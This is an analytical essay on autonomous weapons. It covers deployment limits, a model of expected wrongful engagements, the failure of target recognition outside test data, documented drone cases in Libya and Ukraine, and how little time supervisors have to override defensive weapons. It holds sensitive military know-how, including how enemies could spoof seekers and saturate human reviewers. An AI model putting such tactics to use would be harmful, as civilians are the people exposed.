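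In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that if such a weapon works reliably, its mistakes are fairly predictable, because the civilian objects it hits will be ones that match its profile. A commander who uses it near construction vehicles can foresee that it may hit one. Wood adds that the attack might still be lawful, for instance if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the military advantage outweighs the risk to civilians.

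The claim about predictability is convincing for this weapon, because it is easy to see why a bulldozer resembles a tank to a device that detects metal, noise and vibration. It is less convincing for software that learns from images, because the software may rely on features that nobody chose and that are unrelated to tanks.

### Requiring sensors to agree

Deployers can require several sensors to identify a target before the weapon fires. This rules out objects that resemble a target on only one sensor, such as a metal shed that looks like a vehicle on radar but makes no noise. Wood also suggests running several recognition programs at once and letting any one block an attack.

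Using several sensors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two sensors mistakes 10 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 percent of these vehicles, but if the same vehicles fool both sensors, the figure stays at 10 percent and the second sensor adds nothing. Wood's bulldozer is close to the second case because, like a tank, it is metallic, loud and heavy. A camera would help more, since a bulldozer has a blade and no gun turret, but cameras don't work well in fog or smoke. Programs trained on the same pictures may also make the same mistakes.

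Requiring sensors to agree can stop the weapon from attacking real targets too. Wood points out that a tank crossing soft ground may cause hardly any vibration, so a weapon that needs a seismic reading would never fire. He thinks the deployer could sensibly switch off the seismic sensor there. That seems reasonable, but someone must then remember to switch it back on when the unit moves to harder ground.

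### Confidence thresholds

Recognition software usually gives each identification a confidence score, and the deployer can set a minimum score for an attack. A higher minimum rules out more doubtful identifications, but the weapon will also skip more real targets.

Engineers have long studied this trade-off. In *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Kish (2005) calculated how a searching weapon should vary its sensor threshold and how fast it covers ground during a mission. Varying them made the weapon more effective than keeping them constant. Kish also plotted how the results depend on the number of warheads and the limit on attacks against false targets. That limit is an input to the calculation, so somebody has to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

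A score of 0.95 does not mean that the software is right 95 times out of 100, unless someone has checked this in similar conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on how cars detect objects with laser scanners, explains why a threshold that works in one set of conditions may let through too many errors in another. Four things can go wrong:

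- The scores of correct and wrong detections may overlap more, so no threshold separates them as well as before.
- Wrong detections may make up a larger share of all detections, even if the scores behave as before.
- All the scores may shift up or down, so the same threshold accepts a different share of them.
- The wrong detections may be spread differently over the scanner's successive frames, for example bunched in frames with few accepted detections.

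The second problem is that when real targets are rare, a larger share of the objects a weapon accepts as targets are the wrong ones. This is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at some threshold a weapon accepts 90 percent of tanks and 1 percent of tractors as targets. Among ten tanks and ten tractors, it would accept an average of nine tanks and 0.1 tractors. Among one tank and 200 tractors, it would accept an average of 0.9 tanks and two tractors, so most of its targets would be tractors.

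### No-strike lists

Deployers can also load a list of markings or other identifiers, and the weapon must not attack anything that carries them. The list is most useful for protected objects that fit the target profile. For example, an army may build its ambulances on the same chassis as its troop carriers, and the red cross on the side may be the only difference a camera can see.

The list protects only objects that somebody has put on it and that the sensors can recognise. Radar and microphones can't detect a painted cross, and a camera may miss one that is covered in mud or on the far side of the vehicle. Most civilian vehicles have no distinctive marking, so the list doesn't protect a farmer on a tractor. An enemy may also paint the emblem on vehicles that carry ammunition. Usually the weapon then spares a legitimate target, but the deployer may be tempted to remove the emblem from the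 list, which would expose real ambulances to attack.

### Limits that hold when recognition fails

A limit on area rules out everything beyond the boundary, however the software classifies it. Wood gives the simplest example, a weapon with a range of five miles that won't attack a city fifty miles away. Range alone still allows attacks anywhere within reach of the launch point. A boundary set in software can be much tighter, but it works only if the weapon can determine its position correctly. If the enemy jams or falsifies its satellite navigation, the weapon may search the wrong valley without its software detecting a violation.

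Limiting how long a weapon can search reduces the number of people and vehicles that can enter the area in that time. It also leaves less time for conditions to change between launch and strike, so the deployer's information is less likely to be out of date. It does not protect people who were already in the area when the search began.

Self-deactivation enforces the time limit. Wood assumes that a weapon programmed to switch itself off after an hour will do so unless it malfunctions. Weapons that have been damaged or have crashed are the most likely to malfunction, and one that stays armed on the ground is much like a mine. Even if the weapon does switch itself off, it leaves explosives on the ground where people may find them.

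Limiting the number of engagements caps the harm a weapon can do. A loitering munition that destroys itself when it attacks is limited to one. But the first attack can still be a mistake, and if no enemy is in the area, the weapon can use every shot on things that merely look like enemy targets. The limit also applies to each weapon separately, so a unit that launches twenty munitions has allowed twenty engagements.

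A smaller payload reduces the damage a weapon can do in each engagement, but it doesn't make mistakes less frequent. In Wood's example, a weapon carrying one grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building. It can still kill people beside the building, and a small warhead may cause a large fire if the weapon mistakes a fuel lorry for a military vehicle.

### A simple model

A simple model shows how these limits work together. Call an engagement "wrongful" if the weapon attacks something protected that it has mistaken for a target, whether or not the deployer broke the law. Then:

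**Expected wrongful engagements = (D × A + F × T) × p**

D is the number of protected objects per square kilometre at the start, A is the area in square kilometres, F is the number of protected objects that enter the area per hour, T is the duration in hours, and p is the chance that the weapon mistakes a given protected object for a target. The part in brackets is the number of protected objects the weapon encounters.

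If the objects appear at random around these averages and the weapon's errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of wrongful engagements and e is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to three missions, using invented numbers and a D of 0.2 for each.

| Mission | There at the start (D × A) | Enter later (F × T) | p | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
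|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km square for 1 hour | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.01 | 0.08 | about 8% |
| 20 km square for 12 hours | 0.2 × 400 = 80 | 12 × 12 = 144 | 0.01 | 2.24 | about 89% |
| 5 km square for 1 hour, worse recognition | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 55% |

The first two missions use the same weapon and software. In the second, the sides of the square are four times as long, so the area is sixteen times as large. The perimeter is four times as long, so F rises from 3 to 12. The weapon encounters 224 protected objects instead of 8 and can be expected to make 28 times as many mistakes. An officer who doubles the sides of a search area on a map may not realise how many more mistakes to expect.

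The model assumes the weapon looks at each object once. A drone that circles for hours may pass the same tractor ten times, and if each pass carries an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error rises to almost 10 percent. The formula's result is then too low unless p is the chance of error over the whole mission.

It also assumes that the weapon has enough munitions for every mistake. If the weapon in the second mission has only one munition and there are no real targets in the area, the expected number of wrongful attacks falls from 2.24 to 0.89, but the weapon still has an 89 percent chance of hitting something protected. Limiting the number of attacks can therefore greatly reduce repeated errors, but it may not make the first error any less likely.

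The third mission has the same area and duration as the first, but the weapon is ten times as likely to mistake a protected object for a target, so the expected harm is ten times as high. A deployer who chose the square carefully and counted the tractors correctly could still miss this difference before launch. Reconnaissance can provide estimates of D and F, but p has to come from tests. Limits on area and time therefore keep the expected harm within a known bound only if someone has measured p in conditions like those in which the weapon will operate.

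Without a trustworthy p, the deployer can rely only on the worst-case estimate. In the small mission, that is about eight wrongful engagements, or the number of munitions if the weapon carries fewer. On an empty stretch of sea, the worst case may be close to zero, so the quality of the recognition software hardly matters, but in a town the number of wrongful engagements depends almost entirely on it.

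### Identical weapons and enemy deception

The calculation of the chance of at least one error treats errors as independent, but weapons with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If twenty identical weapons each fly the small mission every day and p is 0.01, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 1.6 a day. If p is instead zero on nine days out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth, because snow on the ground makes the software less accurate, the long-run average is the same, but the unit would have nine days without errors and then about sixteen wrongful engagements in one day.

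After nine days without a mistake, the commander would have good reason to trust the weapons and perhaps widen their search areas. Soldiers make mistakes too, but they don't all start making the same one at once. A limit on each weapon doesn't prevent the whole fleet from making the same mistake. A limit on the whole fleet would do more, as would a rule that only a few weapons fly until someone has checked the first results.

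Deception is a different problem because it lets the enemy influence p. If a unit knows that a weapon looks for large, hot metal objects, it can put heated metal plates on abandoned tractors to make the weapon waste its munitions. It could do the same to tractors that people are using, or park its tanks among them. Tests can't show how often such tricks will work, because the enemy may invent new ones after seeing the weapon in use. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of how software recognises objects in radar images, lists resistance to electronic jamming and "adversarial perturbations" among the requirements for a good system. These perturbations are changes designed to make a program misclassify its input.

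### Target recognition outside test conditions

Recent experiments suggest that p can be much higher in use than in tests. Much of the public evidence concerns synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground in any weather, day or night. Researchers have long tested recognition software for this radar on MSTAR, a 1990s set of images of ten military vehicles. Modern programs identify about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger and more varied set of images, attributes these near-perfect results to test conditions simpler than those in the real world.

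Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of the 99 percent depends on the vehicles. He blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge, and trained a program on what remained. The program still identified the missing vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground in the MSTAR images must therefore contain clues to which vehicle was standing on it. This means a program can score very well on this test without learning much about the vehicles, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

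Shaya then trained a program on the newer images, which show 40 types of civilian vehicle, using only two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The program correctly identified 96.8 percent of the vehicles in other images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent in images from a factory, a city and woodland. When Shaya hid the background, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent, which suggests that the background caused some of the errors but not all of them. A program that other researchers had prepared with about 180,000 radar images did no better, identifying 16.8 percent.

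The downward angle from the radar to the vehicles also affected accuracy. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of training images, average accuracy was 57 percent when the test angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Training on more angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

These figures don't translate directly into p. Shaya's programs had to tell 40 civilian models apart, and confusing two types of van would not by itself lead a weapon to attack. Telling a tank from a van should be easier. But the experiments show that a result of nearly 97 percent in one place can be almost useless for predicting results in another.

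Another of Shaya's experiments is closer to the conditions in which a weapon would operate. Recognition systems compare images with a library of known vehicles, and every library has gaps. Shaya gave a program images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but images of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. The program misidentified almost 90 percent of the vehicles from those ten types as one of the other 30 types. It recognised only 9 percent of them, compared with 22.4 percent when all 40 types had the same gap. It did fairly well on the 30 complete types, so a user might have thought that it worked at that angle.

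A weapon could misidentify a civilian vehicle missing from its library as a military one. That seems more likely if the library contains many kinds of tank and few kinds of tractor, though Shaya didn't test this. He describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted which names the program chose and didn't measure its confidence, so a high confidence threshold might have caught some of them.

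Ordinary cameras have similar problems. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of widely available detection software on new military footage from France and Norway. The researchers came from institutes and arms companies including TNO, Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. The footage wasn't public, so none of the programs could have been trained on it. It showed Soviet-designed tanks and armoured vehicles as well as cars and vans, some partly hidden by trees.

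The programs only had to find people and vehicles and did not have to tell tanks from cars. Liezenga and colleagues measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 percent that rises as a program finds more of the objects and gives fewer false alarms. The best program scored 29.3 percent. On a stricter version, which requires a closer fit around each object, none scored above 10 percent for small objects seen from the air.

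This was partly because the scoring penalized a program when it found a tank but left the gun barrel outside the outline, an error that wouldn't matter to a soldier. The programs had also never trained on military footage, so the results don't show how well a purpose-built weapon would do. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on images from the setting where the software will be used is still crucial.

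Additional training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one program's score on the aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 percent, but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9 percent. So an update that improves a weapon in one role can make it worse in another, and any earlier measurement of p no longer applies.

Training the software on the right images can reduce the problem. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and other institutions, found that software gets worse at finding vehicles from the air when the surroundings, vehicle types, lighting or camera angle change. Adapting the software to new places with the paper's method improved average precision by 4 to 23 percent compared with training only on the original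 images. A deployer with recent pictures of an area might be able to do something similar before a mission, but adapting the software takes time and someone would have to test it again.

Deployers would benefit from knowing when recognition has become worse, but nobody supplies the correct answers during use, so they may have to estimate the software's performance from its own output. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that one family of methods for doing this tends to overestimate performance when conditions have changed. The paper proposes a method meant to avoid this bias in radar detectors, but radar detection is a different task from telling a tank from a tractor.

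Shaya suggests a simpler precaution for viewing angles. A system can measure its viewing angle, calculate how far this is from the angle of the nearest image in its library for each type of vehicle, and refer the case to a human analyst if the gap is large. A weapon that is out of contact can't refer cases to an analyst, but its deployers could program it to hold fire instead. The precaution relies on measuring a difference, and it is much harder to measure how far a town differs from the place where the engineers tested the weapon.

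## Weapons that search for targets after launch

A deployer can plan carefully and still know very little about the attack that follows, because people and vehicles move between launch and strike, and there may be nobody watching who has authority over the weapon. This lack of knowledge matters more the longer the weapon searches and the more ground it covers.

While a weapon is searching, the deployer may not know which object it will hit, where, when, or who will be nearby. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the ICRC says the user of any autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

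Searching for a target after launch adds to the uncertainty that delay creates. A cruise missile may take two hours to reach a particular bridge, but the deployer knows what it will hit, where, and roughly when. The main uncertainty is who will be crossing. If the weapon searches, the deployer is also uncertain about what it will hit and where. A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 150 metres in 15 seconds and 108 kilometres in three hours. After three hours, every vehicle the deployer saw in the area may have left, and others may have arrived. The deployer can use the earlier model of wrongful engagements to calculate an average number of mistakes, but not to determine whether a particular bus is in danger.

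The table compares three typical cases. The times are approximate, and the drone's time is based on an assumed speed of 90 kilometres an hour over the last 500 metres.

| | Homing missile fired at a tank the gunner has seen | Drone that loses its radio link after the operator locks on to a target | Loitering munition that hunts radars over an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object | The gunner picks it | The operator picks it on a screen | The software picks a signal that matches its library |
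| Where | Within a few hundred metres of where the gunner saw it | Within a few hundred metres of where the operator saw it | Anywhere in the patrol area |
| When | Within about 15 seconds | Within about 20 seconds | At any time over several hours, or never |
| Who is nearby | The gunner can look just before firing | The operator can look until the link fails | The deployer has only what people knew about the area before launch |
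| What the machine determines | The path to the tank | The path, and which part of the image is still the target | The object, the place and the time |

In the first two cases a person has seen the object, and the machine only has to keep track of it. The Pentagon would call both weapons semi-autonomous. A civilian car may still pull up beside the tank at the last moment, and an operator without a link can't call off the attack, but the person's uncertainty is limited to one place and a few seconds. The person who launches the loitering munition has approved a description of a target, and may not know whether anything in the area fits it.

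### The Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone, is the standard example of a weapon that searches for targets after launch. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, its crew plans the mission on the ground and sets the patrol area with waypoints. The drone flies there by itself and can patrol for several hours. Its seeker detects radar signals, compares each suspicious one with a library of hostile signals, and ranks the threat. The drone attacks once it has verified the match.

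The manufacturer, IAI, advertises that armed forces can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. In its brochure, *HARPY* (2025), IAI calls the drone "fully autonomous and independent" and claims more than 40 years of operational experience and unmatched success in combat. This is good evidence of what the company designed the Harpy to do, but it doesn't document any particular attack. UN investigators found that one side in Libya's civil war had received a Harpy by April 2020, but this doesn't show that the drone chose a target there.

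Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so the deployer can be fairly confident about what sort of thing the Harpy will hit, even without knowing where or when. But a mobile radar can be parked next to a block of flats, and a seeker that homes in on radar signals can't detect the people inside. Even if the Harpy never mistook anything else for a radar, nobody would have considered who lived beside the one it attacked.

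A newer model can search for much more than radars. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) says that the drone has a camera and heat sensor as well as a radar seeker, and can automatically search for and engage "stationary and moving targets of all types", whether or not they emit signals. Buyers who used it that way would lose the original's main advantage, which is that its targets are hard to confuse with anything civilian. The brochure is not evidence that any buyer has done so.

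### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, The Independent ran the headline *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*, and other outlets ran similar ones. The stories drew on a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo. The panel described a 2020 offensive by forces allied with the government in Tripoli against those of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel added that people had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

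The word "or" means that the uncrewed aircraft, which have pilots on the ground, could have carried out all the attacks. "Remotely engaged" also fits a piloted aircraft better than a weapon with no connection to an operator. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do but doesn't identify an occasion when one did it. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually, so finding one in Libya doesn't show which mode its users chose. The panel's account of the offensive doesn't name anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

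The panel's firmer finding is that Turkey had supplied the Kargu-2 in breach of the embargo. The rest of its account is consistent with an autonomous attack on people but doesn't establish that one occurred.

### Jamming as a reason for autonomy

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence, partly because both armies have a strong reason to make drones independent of their pilots. They jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times. A drone without a radio link avoids this problem and doesn't give away the position of its pilot, which matters because both sides hunt drone pilots. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable is heavy and limits their range.

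Jamming is a good reason to let a drone steer itself, but often not to let it choose its target. If the operator can see a vehicle before the link fails, the operator can lock the drone on to it. If the target is a fuel depot at a known location, the drone can find its way by comparing its camera image with stored satellite pictures. Only when the target moves and the link fails before a person can see it must the operator either let the drone choose or give up the attack. This can happen with lorries far behind the front, and Ukraine says it now attacks Russian logistics up to 200 kilometres behind the line.

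### Drones that finish an attack alone

The best-documented use of AI in these drones is terminal guidance, in which a person chooses the target and software steers the last part of the attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described attacking what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said that without the extra guidance, "we simply could not hit it".

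NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such system, the TFL-1, that its reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot steered the drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the controls, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The manufacturer, The Fourth Law, says that humans select the target and the software takes over for the last 500 metres. The test supports this for the TFL-1 in that mode, but not for every way a military unit might use it.

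Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone works similarly in its usual form, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The operator locks on to a target, and the onboard computer tracks it as a moving shape that stands out from its background. If the link fails, the drone continues. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, so it can't correct an operator who has confused the two. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025.

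Some claims about terminal guidance are probably exaggerated. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet loitering munition, reported that Lancets had struck fast Ukrainian sea drones, and CSIS thought the reported upgrades pointed towards more autonomous attacks. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

It can also be hard to tell whether a weapon is finishing an attack or choosing a target. Mex said that he could set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away and the system would close in once its camera had picked up the target, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described longer-range drones that an operator flies to a designated square on the map. Onboard software then takes over, recognises military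 equipment, locks on and dives, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reported. The ministry's description fits both a drone that finds a particular lorry the operator has already seen in the square, which is terminal guidance with a longer approach, and one that attacks whichever suitable lorry it recognises, in which case the software has selected the target.

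The ministry has also said that a human decides to use the technology. That would be equally true of the Harpy, whose crew decides to launch it, so the statement does not establish that a human decides to attack each lorry.

### Drones that choose their own targets

In spring 2026, people working on these weapons still doubted that anyone was using fully autonomous ones on a large scale. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. One developer said both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. A Ukrainian officer said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see.

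CSIS thinks Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U drone, in combat. Examples that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, which could have connected them to an operator. Those recovered in October and November had no modem, but they did have a camera and a computer running image-recognition software. The missing modem is stronger evidence of autonomy than a manufacturer's advertising, because without one the drones could not have received instructions over a mobile network.

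CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. If software did this, it departed from the deployer's plan rather than just filling in details the deployer had left open. But the drones that still had modems were recovered after this incident, and an operator can also fly the V2U by remote control, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. A person may therefore have redirected the group.

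Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says Ukraine used such weapons earlier. Around mid-2024, he says, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and officially does not field such systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has since acknowledged tests in Russian-held Crimea of drones that select their own targets. No one has reported deaths from those tests.

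The strike on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 is the best-documented case. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that operators had programmed the drone, an adapted Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station and find its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before reaching them and exploded, killing a student and two men.

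Investigators had other evidence besides the missing antenna. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of Kramer's investigation. Its computer wasn't encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code and the terrain pictures it used for navigation. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. This evidence comes from one side in the war. The New York Times photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed their model, but the newspaper didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

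If the Ukrainian account is right, nobody was in the loop after launch, but the software only had to select among objects on a small plot of land. The people who launched the drone knew which petrol station it was heading for and could expect civilians to be there. The deaths resulted from a decision to attack a petrol station in a city and from the drone's failure to get past a building. A pilot might have avoided the building, but the case doesn't show a machine selecting victims its deployers could not have foreseen.

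Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defence technology, describes a far more open-ended mission in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He says one can tell such a drone to move in a certain direction and act on the first warehouse it sees. The deployer then doesn't know which warehouse it will be, who owns it or who is working inside. According to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, Beskrestnov said in October 2026 that Ukraine was detecting dozens of Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia that could navigate and find targets by themselves. So far this count comes from one official, but if he is right, these weapons have gone from experiments to routine use within months.

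### Approving a class of targets

Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, objects that autonomous weapons select targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". Defenders of these weapons can answer that the target profile is human input. The critics' better argument is that approving a class of targets differs from deciding to attack a particular target in it.

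Suppose a doctor going off duty leaves instructions to give penicillin to anyone on the ward who develops a fever. At midnight a new patient arrives with a fever and a penicillin allergy. The doctor decided how to treat fevers, but did not decide to give this patient penicillin, and would not have done so after seeing her chart. Hospitals can work with general instructions because a nurse reads the chart first. When a weapon is out of contact, no one can make that kind of check, so the only checks are the ones people programmed into it.

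Whether an attack on a radar is proportionate depends on who is beside it at the time, which may be impossible to know at launch. Schmitt and Thurnher proposed setting a limit on civilian harm in advance. That works only if the weapon can estimate the harm, which a seeker that detects only radar signals can't do.

The argument no longer holds when the class of targets is narrow enough. If a bay contains one enemy frigate and no other ships, someone who launches a weapon to attack "any frigate in this bay" in the next ten minutes has in effect decided to attack that frigate. Someone who launches a weapon to attack "any lorry in this district today" has decided only that there should be some attacks.

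### The comparison with artillery

Defenders reply that people have long fired weapons without knowing exactly who they would hit. Horowitz points out that humans don't continuously oversee even conventional weapons. Kramer reports that some experts would even require future weapons to have AI, because ordinary artillery shells "just fall without seeing what they will hit".

Artillery crews don't always know who their shells will hit either. A shell may be in the air for a minute, and a family can walk into the target area in that time. Crews also fire at places that nobody is watching, based on a report that may be an hour old. A drone that recognises tanks and ignores everything else might kill fewer civilians than a barrage on a wood where somebody thought there was a tank. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons only because the user doesn't know who will die should also object to much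 use of artillery.

An artillery officer chooses where to aim, so before the crew fires, someone can look at that place, check how far it is from the nearest hospital, or warn the people who live there. If the shell misses, it will usually land fairly near the aim point. A weapon that searches for targets strikes where it finds something that fits its target profile, so the deployer would have to check the whole search area and keep checking it until the weapon had finished. If the weapon makes a mistake, the harm can happen anywhere in that area where an object looks enough like the target. The enemy can also influence where the weapon strikes, for example by driving a tank into a village.

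The drone might kill fewer people than the barrage, which is a reason, perhaps a strong one, to prefer it. But the difference in how much of the attack a person decided would remain.

Older homing weapons are more like the new drones than shells are, since some also search for a target after launch. The comparison works well when a pilot has identified an aircraft and the missile's seeker finds it again seconds later. The Harpy is closer still to the new drones, and armed forces have accepted it for decades. But its users can rely on very little apart from a hostile radar giving off a similar signal. Armoured vehicles are also fairly distinctive, according to Calibre Defence, but both armies in Ukraine depend on civilian vehicles for much of their transport to and from the front. A drone could hardly identify those as military without seeing uniformed soldiers get in, so the Harpy's record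 with radars offers little support for a weapon that searches for vans.

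## How much time a supervisor has to intervene

A weapon that searches a district for hours may have nobody watching it. A gun on a warship usually has a crew nearby who can switch it off, but it may fire before any of them can judge whether it should. Whether the crew can prevent a mistaken shot depends on how many seconds they have and how many they need.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) divides control over an autonomous system into operators' ability to predict what it will do in its surroundings and their ability to correct it when it does something else. Deployment parameters help with prediction, while supervision is supposed to provide correction, which takes time.

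### The time budget

Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile. The time left for a person is roughly:

**Time for a person = (detection distance − last distance at which the threat can be stopped) ÷ closing speed − time the machine needs**

The machine needs time to track the missile, calculate its course and aim. The person has to notice the alert, understand what the object is, decide, and press a button. If these steps take longer than the time left, the person can't override the weapon, even with an override button within reach.

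The table uses invented numbers. The radar detects the missile at 20 kilometres, the ship has to engage it before it comes within 5 kilometres, the machine needs 5 seconds, and a person needs 10 seconds to review one threat.

| Closing speed | Time to cover the 15 km | Time for a person | Threats one person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 50 seconds | 45 seconds | 4 |
| 900 metres per second | about 17 seconds | about 12 seconds | 1 |
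| 1,500 metres per second | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0 |

The slowest of these missiles flies a little below the speed of sound, and the others are supersonic. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2000 report by the US Congress's auditors, already included supersonic missiles among more than 100 existing and planned types of anti-ship missile.

Detection distance matters as much as speed. A missile that skims the waves stays below the radar's horizon until it is fairly close. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) quotes an expert saying that a ship may not see a low missile until it is well within the maximum range of the ship's longer-range interceptors. If the slow missile in the table appears at 10 kilometres instead of 20, the supervisor has about 12 seconds instead of 45, the same as for a missile three times as fast that appears at 20 kilometres.

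The figures in the table are the most time a supervisor could have. A weapon in automatic mode may fire as soon as it has a good shot, so a supervisor gets the full 45 seconds only if the weapon holds fire until the last moment. Waiting that long leaves no time for a second shot if the first one misses. To leave time for a second shot that takes, say, another 10 seconds, the crew must finish deciding 10 seconds earlier. That gives them 35 seconds against the slow missile and less than 2 against the 900-metre-per-second one.

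The consequences of running out of time depend on the crew's role. If they must approve each shot and are too slow, the missile hits the ship. If the gun fires unless they stop it and they are too slow, it fires at whatever it has selected, which could include people it has misidentified as a missile.

A supervisor may have enough time to press a button but too little to add anything useful. Scharre writes that teams of a human and a computer could for some years beat chess computers playing alone, but in games that allowed only 30 to 60 seconds a move, the human added nothing and could introduce errors. The comparison has limits, because a chess computer can see the whole board, while a ship's software may lack something an officer knows, such as that a friendly helicopter is due back. But the officer has to remember it in time, and crews with time to decide have mistakenly shot down an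 airliner and friendly aircraft.

### More threats than one person can check

An attacker can use up a crew's time by sending many missiles at once, called a saturation attack. With the invented numbers above, one person could check four of ten slow missiles that appeared together, and three people could check all ten. Against ten of the 900-metre-per-second missiles, the ship would need ten people, one for each missile. Above 1,000 metres per second, no number of people would be enough, because the time available for each missile is shorter than a single review.

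Spreading the missiles out helps the defenders, but a supervisor can still fall behind. If a slow missile appears every five seconds and one person takes ten seconds to check each, that person checks the first eight in time but is too late for the ninth. An attacker who knows roughly how long a review takes can choose the spacing accordingly and fill some of the gaps with cheap drones.

Lack of time is the main reason armed forces give for letting defensive weapons fire without approval. Scharre reported in 2016 that at least 30 countries had air, rocket or missile defences with a mode in which the weapon fires by itself while a person watches.

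Software can shorten each review by sorting the evidence first, but then the person reviews less of it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models that would combine reports from many sensors. In one of her examples, a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracker measures it at 38. The agent infers that both have detected the same vehicle, so the supervisor sees one vehicle on the screen instead of two.

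That saves the supervisor time, but the supervisor also accepts an interpretation without examining it. Davidovic argues that human judgement becomes largely ineffective at the steps where such an agent does the interpreting, though she concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with these agents. Any display that shows symbols instead of raw radar returns has a milder form of this problem. A crew can check four symbols in 45 seconds, but they could not review the evidence behind each one in that time.

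### Phalanx and similar defences

A destroyer first fires long-range interceptors at an incoming missile, and may then use shorter-range missiles and its main gun. Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, fires at missiles that get past these defences, when the crew have the least time to intervene.

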